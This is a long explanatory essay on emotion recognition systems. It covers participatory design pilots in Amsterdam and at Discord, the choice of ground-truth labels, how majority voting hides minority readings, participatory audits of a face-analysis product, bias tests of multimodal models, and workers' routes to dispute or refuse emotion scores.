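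So people can still reject the whole idea after seeing a demonstration. But the Georgia Tech researchers were openly critical of the technology and had nothing to sell, so a vendor's demonstration might well go differently. The findings are also preliminary, since the researchers hadn't finished analysing their data when they described the workshops in July 2025. The workshops were meant to inform people and collect their views, so there was no product to change when a participant modelled a better system in clay.

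### Two pilots of early engagement

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the consultancy SocietyInside have written guidance for organisations that want to involve people in AI projects. The current version, *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), recommends a purpose that participants share, a process they can trust and an effect they can see. ECNL tried out the guidance with the chat platform Discord and the city of Amsterdam, but neither pilot concerned emotion recognition.

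Discord was developing models to detect bullying and harassment, particularly among teenagers. ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) lists five consultations between June 2024 and February 2025, including one online with young people. Foundations paid for ECNL's time, while Discord covered travel, venues and payments to online participants. ECNL says perhaps its most important lesson was to start at the ideas stage, because its advice could then influence several product areas. It also says that starting early meant there was less concrete information to share and the direction was less clear.

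Participants could contribute without seeing a product because they were describing their own lives. According to Discord's *Designing safer player spaces with AI*, they explained that what sounds like aggression to an outsider may be how a team bonds, and that teenagers' slang changes weekly, with sarcasm that can reverse a message's meaning. It is less clear what Discord did with this input. ECNL could only make recommendations, and Discord's account says the company is "actively reviewing these findings" without listing any changes.

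Amsterdam's pilot is better documented. The city wanted "scan bikes", whose cameras and software would recognise objects in the streets, such as building containers. The department that enforces rules in public spaces had commissioned the work to stop heavy objects from collapsing weak bridges and quay walls, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Object Recognition Public Space*. The City of Amsterdam (2024) surveyed 862 residents in August 2023, held a first meeting with ten residents in February 2024, and ran design sessions from April to June. Residents discussed four options for data, from storing many images to keeping only the location of each object. They also suggested lights, stickers and QR codes to make the bikes recognisable.

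ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) describes a focus group of about 40 people, some of whom asked whether the city's scanning vehicle should exist at all. The project team let them pursue the question and explore less intrusive alternatives. A panel of 15, chosen to include critics of AI, then worked on the design. ECNL reports that the city changed how long it kept data, what the vehicle looked like, and when, where and how often it scanned.

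The scanning went ahead. The register listed the system as in use in June 2025, and a 2026 presentation by Ding describes bikes collecting 20,000 to 30,000 images a week. About two-thirds of the people the city surveyed were positive about the scanning cars it already used, so going ahead doesn't prove that it ignored the objectors. But residents joined too late to influence the decision to look for containers with cameras, though they could still influence the bike. The City of Amsterdam's *Ethical data collection public space*, which sets out plans for the residents' panel, describes image-recognition software that the team had already developed.

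### The costs and their remedies

Amsterdam budgeted €30,000 for participation, and the process took months longer than ordinary AI development. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* criticizes companies for often seeing such work as a bottleneck. Delay can also hurt the people a project is meant to help. If the stroke unit's app works, nurses will miss some depressed patients it could have identified during each month that workshops delay it.

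Amsterdam tried to save time by continuing the technical work while residents met. This helps, but each week of building makes a fundamental objection harder to accept. The stroke unit could instead spend a fixed six weeks deciding whether to have an app and what it should be for, and leave the details until there is a prototype. It would then have to redo some work when patients disliked the details.

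Participants also give something up, usually their time. A patient may spend four unpaid afternoons in meetings with managers who attend on full salary. ECNL and SocietyInside recommend paying people for their time and travel, offering childcare, and paying civil society groups too. In the Discord pilot, ECNL found that arranging gift cards and other practicalities took up time it would rather have spent on the discussions. Payment can also affect some people's disability benefits, so an organiser needs to check the rules before offering it.

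Talking about low mood after a stroke can distress researchers as well as patients. Hamidi, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Engaging with Users and Stakeholders*, proposed a workshop on the distress that researchers experience in sensitive settings. The app is supposed to help depressed patients, so it would be better to include them than to protect them by leaving them out. The organiser can tell everyone beforehand what the session will cover, let them leave without giving a reason, and have a clinician from outside the project available, though stroke units have little clinician time to spare. The organiser can also ask who should receive an alert without asking anyone to describe their worst week, but may then miss something that a patient would have mentioned only while telling the whole story.

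Starting early carries a particular risk of raising expectations, because the questions are so open. If the hospital asks patients what would help them, many will say more physiotherapy, but the hospital may only have a grant for software. ECNL and SocietyInside advise organisers to say in advance what they can't change, so that people can decide whether to come. Amsterdam's residents valued knowing how much influence they had. Some people will stay away as a result of being told the limits, quite possibly the sharpest critics. Managers also have to agree, before hearing from any patients, on what they would give up. Afterwards, someone has to tell participants what became of their suggestions, as Amsterdam's team did with a summary after each session, and this takes staff time that few budgets include.

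Commercial secrecy causes most trouble at the start of a project, when a vendor has the most to lose from a leak. The usual solution is a confidentiality agreement, which protects the vendor but stops patients who sign it from asking a patients' organisation for advice or warning anyone about what they have seen. The vendor could instead keep the model secret and disclose what the app records, what it infers and who receives the result. Patients need little more than that to judge whether they want the app. A competitor may learn of the plan, but that risk seems fair in return for permission to analyse the voices of people who are ill. If the vendor won't disclose even this, an organiser can build a stand-in for the app, as Georgia Tech did, but it may make different mistakes from the real product.

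Volunteers seldom represent everyone the system will affect. Amsterdam recruited its residents' panel through a survey of people who had already joined the city's research panel. The brokers whom Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed relied heavily on organisations they already knew, and one asked of potential recruits, "who cares enough to be part of it in the first place?" At the stroke unit, the volunteers would mostly be patients who speak easily. Patients who struggle to speak would be missing, although the app is more likely to misread them. The hospital could visit these patients at home with a speech therapist, but each visit might cost as much as several ordinary meetings. It could also choose a deliberately varied panel, as Amsterdam did, but the hospital would then decide which differences matter. On a panel of 15, one person may have to represent everyone with aphasia (difficulty using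 or understanding language after brain damage).

Affected people also disagree with each other. A patient may want to be the only one who sees his results, while his daughter wants an alert on her phone and the nurse wants fewer alerts. The patient and his daughter cannot both get what they want, though rights that appear to conflict do sometimes turn out to support each other. ECNL and SocietyInside write that this often happens when people think creatively together. Patients and relatives should meet separately at first, so that patients don't have to argue with their relatives in front of others, and the hospital should settle beforehand who decides what. Patients have the strongest claim to decide who sees their results. This approach requires more meetings, and under a clear rule a daughter with good reason to worry may get no alert.

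The last cost may not appear for years. An article on the policy site OECD.AI, *stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, warns that "We consulted the community" can become a justification for deployment after the community has lost any say in the system. This form of participation-washing can begin with an honest consultation. For example, patients might approve an app that sends alerts to a nurse, and two years later the hospital might cite their approval when it starts sending the alerts to employers' health schemes too.

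To prevent this, participants can put their agreement in writing, limit it to a named version, purpose and set of recipients, and say that it lapses if any of these changes. The hospital would have to go back to patients before each major change, which costs money and could delay a useful improvement, and patients would have to keep taking part.

### Earlier, or more than once

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) reviewed tools for responsible AI and found very few that affected communities could use in the early stages of a project. It warns that these communities may have a say only after harm has occurred. The OECD.AI article makes the opposite criticism, that many participatory projects involve communities during design and then dissolve once the system launches. Both can be right, because projects that set out to be participatory tend to start early and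 end at launch, while most companies start late.

The case for involving people early is strongest for decisions about a system's purpose. If a hospital waits until its app is running to ask stroke patients whether they want their voices analysed, they can only ask it to reverse a decision it has already made. Exercises for anticipating harm are also most useful while the hospital can still act on the results.

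But an early meeting can't replace a later one. In July 2024, after the design sessions, researchers in Amsterdam took the scan bike into the street and watched how people reacted. Many didn't fully understand what it was for. The panel members couldn't have shown this, since they had spent months learning about the bike. Also, if slang changes weekly, what teenagers told Discord at the ideas stage will be out of date by launch.

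*Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites projects in which repeated engagement shaped the outcome, and both of ECNL's pilots involved more than one event. This evidence doesn't show how many meetings are enough. Neither pilot compared people who joined early with people who joined late, and the organisations that ran the pilots also wrote the reports of their success. Repeated meetings can also make a panel less like the patients who will use the app for the first time at home. After a year, panel members know the developers by name and understand their deadlines, which makes them easier to work with but less typical of those patients. Replacing a third of the panel each year would help, although the hospital would have to explain the project again to each new group.

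Involving people earlier is therefore not always better. If an organiser can hold only one meeting, the best time for it depends on how hard the system would be to undo. If the hospital is about to sign a five-year contract and move the nurse to another ward, it needs to hear from patients first. But if it is renting the app for three months and the nurse is still phoning, everyone would probably learn more from a meeting in the second month, provided patients could still end the trial.

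If the budget covers several meetings, patients can use the first to make sure the later ones can still influence the decision. They may not yet know whether the app will mistake a tired voice for a sad one, but they can ask for a break clause in the contract, for the phone calls to continue during the trial, and for a date on which they and the clinicians will decide whether to keep the app.

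## Labelling and testing with the people measured

To test whether the stroke unit's app mistakes tired voices for sad ones, the developer needs a way to decide what each voice expressed. The developer can ask the patient, ask people who listen to the recording, or measure something in the patient's body. The result depends on this choice, because the app's "accuracy" is only its agreement with whichever answer the developer treats as ground truth.

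### Whose account counts as correct

| Source | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What the person says she feels | Feelings she can't identify, has forgotten or would rather hide |
| Observers' judgement | How she comes across to those observers | What she feels, or how she comes across to anyone else |
| Physiological measure | That her pulse, sweating or brain activity changed | Which emotion she felt, or whether an emotion caused the change |

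Most large collections of recordings come only with observers' labels, which can be a poor substitute for asking the speaker. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, used recordings in which both the speakers and outside observers had rated how pleasant and how energetic the speaker's emotional state was. Their measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. In 273 monologues that speakers rated straight after talking, agreement between speakers and observers was 0.35 on pleasantness. They did not agree on energy, where the score was −0.18.

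The researchers also trained a speech model on observers' ratings of podcasts. On the monologues, its energy scores agreed fairly well with the observers' ratings (0.48) but hardly at all with the speakers' own (0.03). A developer's decision to release this model would therefore probably depend on which ratings they tested it against. A language model given the transcripts agreed with the speakers no better on energy (0.04) but reached 0.34 on pleasantness.

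Agreement was much higher, at 0.56 for energy and 0.78 for pleasantness, in a collection of acted conversations whose speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the ratings is the likely reason. A speaker who watches herself on video may be judging her face and voice much as a stranger would. This is a drawback of collecting self-reports this way, though the higher agreement may tempt developers to do it.

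The models did best when people talked about something that mattered to them. The language model's agreement with speakers on pleasantness rose to 0.8 for the most significant monologues and was near zero for the least significant. The same model had classified the monologues by significance, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those classifications by hand. If the result holds up, software may do reasonably well with a caller describing a bereavement and badly with one changing her address.

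Someone still has to label physiological measures with emotions, even though these measures seem more objective. In *Translating Emotions to Annotations*, Singh, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) showed 37 people in India eight short videos each in a virtual reality headset, with scenes such as a roller coaster, a beach and the aftermath of an earthquake. Finger sensors recorded participants' pulse and skin conductance, and participants rated their emotions after each video. The ratings changed with the type of video, but heart rate variability and average skin conductance did not change significantly.

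A developer who relied on these two measures would have struggled to tell the beach from the earthquake. The participants' bodies may still have reacted differently to the two, because the study was small and reduced each signal to a single summary figure. The ratings may also have been wrong, since some participants reasoned that an earthquake is bad and so their rating ought to be negative.

Brain activity doesn't come labelled with emotions either. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) reports that an AI model's way of organising 2,180 emotional videos predicted activity in viewers' emotion-processing brain networks better than people's own ratings did. The model compared the videos rather than assessing the viewers, so the result doesn't show that AI can identify people's feelings better than they can, although a vendor could cite it as evidence of that.

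Researchers disagree about how much authority to give people's own reports of their feelings. Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, point out that relying entirely on self-reports assumes that people can report their feelings consistently and accurately. Howell and colleagues accept that self-reports have flaws but argue that auditors of emotion recognition must treat them as ground truth because, ethically, people should keep authority over how their own feelings are described.

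Vendors should test the claim they make. If a dashboard is supposed to show how agents feel, the vendor should compare its readings with what agents say they feel, rather than with how they sound to callers. If it is supposed to show how agents sound to callers, callers should supply the labels, because crowd workers who have never phoned the company are a weak substitute.

### How a majority vote hides a minority reading

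Observers also disagree, and developers usually settle this by majority vote. Suppose 10 percent of a pool of labellers are autistic, and they all hear a certain flat tone of voice as calm, while everyone else hears it as cold. If the developer draws five labellers at random for each clip, a clip in that tone gets the label "calm" only if at least three of the five are autistic.

The chance that three particular labellers are autistic and the other two are not is 0.1³ × 0.9². There are ten ways to choose three labellers out of five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five:

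- Exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- All five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

These add up to 0.00856, or about 0.9 percent. Out of 1,000 such clips, the vote would label about nine as calm. For another 401, one or two labellers would say "calm" but be outvoted. Nobody from the group would hear the remaining 590.

Hiring more labellers, which normally makes labels more reliable, makes this worse. The group wins the vote on 2.8 percent of clips with three labellers per clip, 0.9 percent with five and only 0.03 percent with eleven. In practice, the other labellers may split between several emotions, and the group could then sometimes win with two votes out of five. But a small group that reads emotions differently from the rest will nearly always lose.

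The developer could instead keep every label. On average, 10 percent of the labels would then be "calm", however many people heard each clip, and more labellers would make each clip's proportions more precise. A model trained on these labels could learn to output "90 percent cold, 10 percent calm".

That is a fairer record of what labellers heard, but it doesn't show which of them were right about the speaker. If she is autistic, the 10 percent may well understand her better than the 90 percent. The minority reading also disappears again if the dashboard shows only the most likely emotion, in which case her supervisor will see "cold".

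Mohammad also points out that some rare labels are mistakes, malicious answers or prejudice. A developer who keeps every label has to separate these from valid minority readings, and the numbers alone don't show which is which. He suggests that developers consider publishing separate sets of labels from the relevant groups, so that anyone using the data can see where the groups differ.

Developers can also choose labellers for what they know instead of at random. In *The Many Faces of Anger*, Javadi and Lim (2021) had people fluent in the relevant culture label videos of negative emotions. The labellers used six labels and 13 emojis, choosing more than one where appropriate. For the flat-voiced clips, a developer could pay a panel of autistic labellers, who would no longer be outnumbered. They would still be observers and could be wrong about any particular speaker.

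Newer tests of AI models often still accept only one correct answer. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) includes an example photograph with the correct answer "sadness". One model answered "neutral", explaining that the eyebrows were relaxed and the mouth was closed. The test counts this as an error, although it may be a good description of the face.

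### What people who supply the data would change

After the participants watched the virtual reality videos, Singh and colleagues interviewed all 37 of them. One of the two questionnaires used pictures to represent scales such as pleasant to unpleasant. Participants found this hard for mixed emotions, such as the fear and excitement they felt while watching someone speed-fly down a mountain. The other questionnaire listed emotion words, which suited mixed feelings better but included words such as "hostile" and "guilty" that most participants never needed. Several struggled to turn a feeling into a number and preferred to explain it in an interview.

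They also wanted the order of the questions varied, because the same order after every video let people answer without much thought. They preferred to take off the headset between videos, to let one emotion fade and to fill in the form. Some wanted more time with the unpleasant videos, because they took longer to connect with these than with the pleasant ones. Others wanted to know at the start what a video was about, because they had spent a calm scene waiting for something to jump out.

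Their explanations also show how much a rating alone leaves out. One woman was sad during a war scene because she has a friend in the army. Another participant felt little because he knew the Second World War was over. A developer who saw only a high and a low score for sadness might treat one score as noise.

Singh and colleagues recommend letting people describe their emotions in text or speech and asking about their relationship to what they saw. They also recommend methods that need fewer labels from participants, such as treating signals recorded at night as rest. This would save participants work, but it would also label an insomniac's worst hours as restful without asking her.

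Outside the laboratory, people may not want to provide labels at all. For *AnnoSense*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 75 people, interviewed 32 and held group discussions with 12 mental health professionals about recording emotions in everyday life. Forty-seven survey respondents (62.7 percent) answered "No" when asked whether they would like to label their emotions daily. The paper later describes this as reluctance to use digital tools, but the question didn't mention digital tools, and some respondents may not want to label their emotions on paper either. Most respondents were young and well educated, and the researchers recruited them through social media and their own institute, so the percentage is weak evidence about other populations.

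People gave lack of time, fear of overthinking and privacy as reasons. One man who already used a mood-tracking app often ignored it because its notifications arrived just as he started work. Preferred methods also varied. About 27 percent of the preferences were for a list of emotions and 20 percent for writing freely, while some interviewees would rather have shared a song, a photograph or a sketch. One suggested quick scales for ordinary days and optional writing when a feeling was extreme. Participants also wanted to learn something from their own data, instead of only handing it over.

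The researchers turned these answers into 15 guidelines. Several follow directly from what participants said, such as letting them choose how often to respond and offering both scales and free description. Others could make the privacy problem worse, because they suggest collecting details of past trauma, asking relatives for their assessments, and adding data on location, phone use and social media. Participants would choose which people and data streams could contribute, but someone who finds one question a day intrusive is unlikely to welcome this extra collection. The researchers asked 25 experts in emotion AI, rather than the participants, to evaluate the guidelines.

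The refusals also affect what a model can learn. A developer who trains only on people willing to report their feelings every day leaves out most people like these respondents, possibly including the most private. Paying participants and asking less often would persuade some of them to take part. The developer should publish how many people declined, because otherwise the data will look more representative than they are.

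### Twenty-two people check the software against themselves

Phoebe Sengers and other researchers introduced reflective design in 2005. Designers who use this approach try to make people notice assumptions they normally take for granted, including those behind the technology in front of them. Sengers and her colleagues wrote that technology should "support skepticism about and reinterpretation of its own working". Designers would use ordinary user testing to learn how to make an emotion dashboard easier to read, whereas a reflective design might lead people to question whether the dashboard detects emotions at all.

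Howell and colleagues applied this approach to MorphCast, a commercial system that analyses faces. They recruited 22 adults across the US, all under 40, and met each one online to explain how the technology works and what its benefits and risks are. The participants then used a web form on their phones for about a week. The researchers asked for around ten entries, and each person made from a few to more than 15.

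For each entry, the participant photographed her face and surroundings, described what was happening and wrote how she felt in her own words. The form showed her MorphCast's result only after she had done this. The result gave percentages for emotions such as anger and happiness, along with adjectives such as "suspicious" or "longing". She described the result, rated its accuracy from 1 to 5 and wrote her reaction. Afterwards, a researcher interviewed her for about an hour and went back over her entries.

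The order matters because a participant who sees "sad" first may start to wonder whether she is sad. It also reverses the usual arrangement, in which software is used to avoid asking people how they feel. Participants chose when to send a photograph, so the researchers could study monitoring without secretly monitoring anyone.

Several participants found that MorphCast kept making the same mistake about them. It labelled one man "neutral" whatever he felt, and it often labelled three women "sad" when they weren't. One of the women already knew that her resting face looked upset to other people, but another began to doubt herself. The third decided that the software wasn't really wrong, since her face did look sad and the software had no information about the context.

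Some labels hurt more than others. Two men kept getting the label "disgust". One took it to suggest that he was disgusting, and wondered whether racial bias was involved. The other objected that "this is just my face". A third man got "suspicious" and "distrustful" for his normal expression. Teachers had blamed him at school for things he hadn't done, and the idea of police seeing such a label frightened him. Accuracy scores don't reflect this difference, because they give a wrong "disgust" the same weight as a wrong "surprise".

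Participants also had theories about the causes of the errors, which the study could not confirm:

- **Lighting:** Several thought the results were worse in dim light, and one started taking his photographs in brighter places.
- **Glasses:** Two thought the software worked better when they took their glasses off, but another noticed no difference with sunglasses.
- **Make-up:** One suggested that eyeliner might make a person look more awake.
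- **Who they were:** Participants suspected that the software did worse with Indian people, bearded men, autistic people, women or certain age groups.

The suspicions about lighting and glasses match problems that other researchers have found in similar systems. The other suspicions are plausible, but nobody in the study tested them. To test the one about glasses, a researcher could photograph 200 people making the same expression with and without their glasses and compare the system's results. Without the participants, she might not have known which comparisons to make.

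Howell and colleagues recommend that developers remove or rename labels such as "disgust" and "suspicious", require more certainty before showing them, or add guidance on how to interpret them. Removing them seems best where the person reading the result has power over the person measured, because a manager who ignores a dashboard's colours will probably ignore its guidance too.

They also want developers to accept that people's facial expressions may not match their feelings, instead of trying to eliminate the mismatch, and to stop assuming that an emotion is about whatever is happening nearby. People should be able to contest results, and developers should sometimes decide not to build the system. For future audits, they recommend treating participants as the authority on their own emotions, making errors easy to report during everyday use, and discussing the results with participants.

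The researchers hadn't planned to audit MorphCast and noticed only later that participants had been finding errors. Their second round of analysis concentrated on criticisms and mistakes. They had also designed the form to encourage scepticism and told participants about the risks beforehand. The study is therefore good evidence that these errors happen and matter to people, but the number of complaints doesn't measure how often MorphCast is wrong.

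### A day at the office

Kaur and colleagues measured how often an emotion recognition tool disagreed with people's own reports of their emotions. Fifteen employees of a large technology company let the webcam-based tool analyse their faces for one working day and wrote in a diary about every half hour. The researchers sorted the diary entries and the tool's results into positive, negative and neutral, and compared the two at 215 moments.

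The tool's main emotion matched the diary 35.4 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for picking one of the three categories at random. The researchers then tried new measures, such as sudden departures from a person's usual expression, and added information about people's tasks and computer activity. This raised the match to 58.6 percent. They seem to have developed these measures on the same 15 people, so the figure might be lower for others.

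The tool's emotion detector was about 87 percent accurate, measured in the usual way by agreement with crowd workers' labels. It was trained on labels that kept the workers' disagreements, so a face could count as 75 percent fear and 25 percent anger. Such labels preserve minority readings of a face, but they don't establish what the person feels.

The next day, the researchers showed participants charts of the tool's results with their diary entries on top. Participants judged 183 of the 215 points, or 85 percent, to be accurate. This is much higher than the earlier 35.4 percent, perhaps partly because the charts also showed typing and other activity, and because many participants had expected the tool to be hopeless. People may also be good at finding reasons why a label fits once they have seen it. A vendor that demonstrates its product and then asks "Was that right?" could easily get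 a similarly high figure.

One participant noticed that the tool recorded yawns as surprise. The researchers had counted surprise as positive, so a tired employee could appear to be having a good day.

### Tests of newer systems

The same kind of error still occurs. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), people talked to an AI assistant while software analysed their faces, and the researchers compared the results with self-reports. People said they were attentive eight times, and in five of those cases the software classified their expression as disgust. It mostly classified calm people as angry, disgusted or sad. The researchers attributed this to the serious faces people make when they concentrate. Howell's participants had also complained about "disgust", so any developer of face analysis should check how its product classifies people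 who are paying attention.

Large AI models that handle images and sound can now label emotions without a specialised detector. Most recent tests compare their labels with observers' judgements rather than those of the people measured. *EmoS* (2026) tried Gemini 3 and a Qwen model on a pilot set. Both scored below 70 percent at choosing between seven categories, so the study used three human labellers for each item instead. Newer models may well do better. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that models which did fairly well at rating emotional intensity in one set of recordings did poorly on real parliamentary speeches. It also found signs of bias between male and female speakers.

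Some audits don't need ground truth. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) gave models including GPT-5 the same description of a scene twice, changing only the person's gender. If the predicted emotion changes, gender must have influenced it, whatever the person felt. An agent could run a similar test on a written complaint by changing the name at the bottom. The method can reveal unequal treatment, but a model that misjudges everyone in the same way would pass.

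Voice analysis may need particular attention. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models on tasks such as transcribing speech and estimating age. Differences between groups were generally small for images and video, but accuracy on audio varied considerably with age, gender and language. None of the tasks was emotion recognition, so the results don't show how well call-centre software would perform, but they are a reason to test it on different groups of speakers.

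Other researchers simulate the groups. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* had a Llama model identify emotions in invented situations from the point of view of different kinds of people. The model was less accurate for under-represented groups, and least accurate for low-income Black women. No such women took part, so the result is about how the model portrays them. Accuracy also depended heavily on the list of emotions. With no group specified, the model was right 15.2 percent of the time when choosing from 135 emotion words, and 87.1 percent when the researchers grouped the words into six broad categories.

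### How an average hides a group

A vendor might test its software on one recording from each of 1,000 agents, 50 of whom have slurred speech. The software correctly labels 760 of the 950 recordings from agents without slurred speech (80 percent) and 20 of the 50 from agents with it (40 percent). That is 780 correct out of 1,000, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 78 percent accuracy.

If the vendor had left out the 50 agents, the figure would have been 80 percent, so being wrong about most of them lowers it by only two percentage points. An update could raise accuracy for the 950 to 84 percent, halve it for the 50 to 20 percent, and still improve the overall figure to 80.8 percent.

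Reporting results separately for each group, as Mohammad advises, would expose the gap, but he warns that people who belong to several groups at once are easy to overlook. Fifty agents with slurred speech might include only four who also speak English as a second language. Even for all 50, with one recording each, a measured accuracy of 40 percent means the true figure could plausibly be between about 26 and 54 percent. A vendor that wants a precise figure for a small group has to recruit more people from that group than a random sample would contain.

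The vendor may not need agents to disclose a diagnosis. Mohammad suggests it is sometimes better to group people by what affects the signal than by social category, for instance by skin tone instead of race when testing face recognition. The vendor could similarly group recordings by how slurred the speech is, whatever the cause.

Separate accuracy figures for each group can still mislead if the labels come from observers. If most labellers hear slurred speech as sad and the software repeats their mistake, its accuracy for agents with slurred speech could look as good as for everyone else. The figures for each group therefore need to be based on self-reports from its members.

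### What participatory audits can't do

A participatory audit, in which the people subject to a system look for its errors and harms, is better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are. A random group of 22 people will almost certainly include someone who experiences an error that affects one person in five, but it has a 32 percent chance (0.95²²) of missing an error that affects one in 20. Volunteers also aren't a random group, and people whom other software has already misread may be especially keen to take part.

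A small audit can't establish a system's error rate, and finding no problems doesn't show that the system is safe. But a vendor shouldn't dismiss the audit's findings as anecdotes. If the software repeatedly labels one autistic agent as hostile, that is enough reason to run a larger test with autistic agents, and to stop showing her label to her supervisor in the meantime.

Howell and colleagues tested only one version of MorphCast, and later versions or other products may make different mistakes. To keep the findings current, an operator could have some agents repeat the comparison after each major update, during paid time and without their managers seeing the entries.

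Repeating the audit won't settle whether anyone should use the software because, as Howell and colleagues note, audits evaluate how well an algorithm performs its claimed task, not whether it should perform that task. Their open-ended interviews let participants raise the wider question, but an agent who objects even to correct results could not say so on a form that collects only accuracy ratings.

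## Disputing a result, refusing a system and bargaining over its use

An agent may object that a "hostile" label was wrong. She may object to her scores affecting her bonus, even if they are accurate. Or she may think that nobody should sell software that scores employees' emotions. Different people decide each of these challenges.

| What she challenges | What she has to argue | Who can decide | What she gets if she wins |
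|---|---|---|---|
| One result | The label doesn't fit that call | A manager or an appeal panel | A corrected record |
| A use | Scores shouldn't count towards pay here | The employer, alone or with a union or works council; sometimes a court | A new rule for the workplace |
| The system's existence | No employer should have this software | The vendor or a legislature | A withdrawn product or a ban |

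Winning one kind of challenge may not settle the others. If a manager deletes the label "hostile", the software will still keep scoring the agent. Banning the software won't by itself cancel the warning she got because of it last year. A good appeals process can even help a bad use continue, because the operator can cite the process whenever someone asks why the scores affect pay.

Disputing results one at a time also takes more time than most agents have. Suppose an agent handles 60 calls a day for 20 days a month, and the software mislabels a fifth of them. At ten minutes per dispute, she would spend 40 hours a month correcting 240 wrong labels. Appeals therefore suit rare results with serious consequences, such as a disciplinary warning. Frequent small errors are better addressed by challenging the use of the software.

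### What disputing a result requires

The agent first has to know that software scored her and that somebody relied on the score, which is often unclear. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf woman. The software company Intuit had turned her down for promotion after a video interview on the platform HireVue. HireVue replied that no AI had assessed the interview. An applicant usually can't check which account is right.

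The agent also needs access to the inference, because a summary such as "Your tone score was low in March" is too vague to dispute. She needs the label, the recording it came from, an explanation of what the label is supposed to mean, and a list of the people who saw it. Vendors tend to treat some of this as a trade secret, but she can dispute a label without knowing how the model works.

Then someone must be able to overturn the result. A supervisor who can only attach a comment to the file can't do this, nor can one with three minutes per appeal. Even a reviewer with authority may just agree with the software. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite research showing that human reviewers can defer to the recommendations they are supposed to check. A reviewer could guard against this by listening to the call and writing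 down a judgement before seeing the label. If the agent wins, the operator also has to correct whatever used the label, including her monthly average and any bonus that depended on it.

British law already gives people some of these rights, but only against certain decisions. According to the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on workplace monitoring, a person can make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge the outcome when a decision is based *solely* on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. These safeguards probably don't apply if a supervisor considers an agent's score before disciplining her, but they may if the supervisor's involvement was only token. The agent's right to contest the decision can therefore depend on how much thought her supervisor gave it, which would be hard for her to prove.

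### Why "I was not angry" is hard to prove

Suppose a bank statement shows a £200 withdrawal that the customer didn't make. She can show she was abroad that day, and the bank can check the cash machine's log and camera. Both sides agree on what it would mean for her to be right and which records would settle the dispute.

An agent who says "I was not angry" has no such record, because neither the call recording nor a heart-rate monitor can establish what she felt. Her account is the best evidence, but she has an interest in denying the anger, and by the time she appeals she may barely remember the call.

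The operator may also argue that there is nothing to correct, because the log accurately records that the software produced the label "angry". The UK's data protection regulator similarly advises that a recorded opinion isn't necessarily inaccurate just because the person it describes disagrees with it. The agent could then have a note of her disagreement added to her file, but the label would stay.

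Whichever side has to prove its claim about whether the agent was angry will therefore nearly always lose, though the operator can win if she admits that she was. Placing the burden of proof on the operator is fairer, since the operator chose the software, holds the recordings and benefits from the scores.

An agent could then cancel a bad score by denying it, and managers will object to this. But the operator could still discipline her for shouting at a caller or hanging up on him. A reviewer can hear this on the recording, and she can use the same recording to contest it. The operator would lose only the ability to discipline her for a feeling that nobody can verify.

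A vendor can avoid the problem by claiming only that an agent *sounded* angry. Her denial that she was angry doesn't refute this claim, but other evidence can. The reviewer could ask several listeners who haven't seen the label how she sounded, including some who are used to speech like hers if she is deaf or autistic.

People sometimes have to act on a result before they can dispute it. When an alarm indicates that a lorry driver is falling asleep, he should pull over even if he feels fine. He can dispute the alarm afterwards, before anyone uses it to cut his shifts.

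### Why people want an appeal

In an experiment with 1,919 US job seekers, Wang and colleagues tested whether a good enough AI hiring system would make appeals unnecessary, as it would if people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes. None of the systems they described inferred emotions.

Each participant made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision and the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent). They also varied whether the system offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), a human review after rejection (an appeal), and an independent audit for bias. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a system.

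| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

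The main test was whether people valued appeals more when errors were common. If reviewers reversed half of all wrongful rejections, appeals would help five out of 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of them, and 15 when it wrongly rejected 30 percent. People who valued appeals only as a way to correct errors should have valued them more at the higher error rate.

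As the error rate changed, the value of the appeal, the opt-out and the audit stayed within the five percentage points that the researchers had decided, before looking at the data, to treat as negligible. The appeal and the opt-out also stayed within a stricter limit of three points. Human involvement was the exception. Its advantage was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest. If anything, this is the opposite of what the error-correction theory predicts, though the result depended on the statistical model.

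One explanation is that a right to appeal shows applicants some respect, whatever the error rate. But Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may also doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. Another possibility is that people comparing two lists of features just count the attractive ones without working out how an appeal and an error rate combine, which would produce much the same result.

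The choices were also hypothetical. Appeals cost nothing in the experiment, participants couldn't reject both systems, and every system they judged made errors. The results suggest that applicants would still care about appeals if an employer cut wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent, but they don't show that people would want appeals if the software made no errors.

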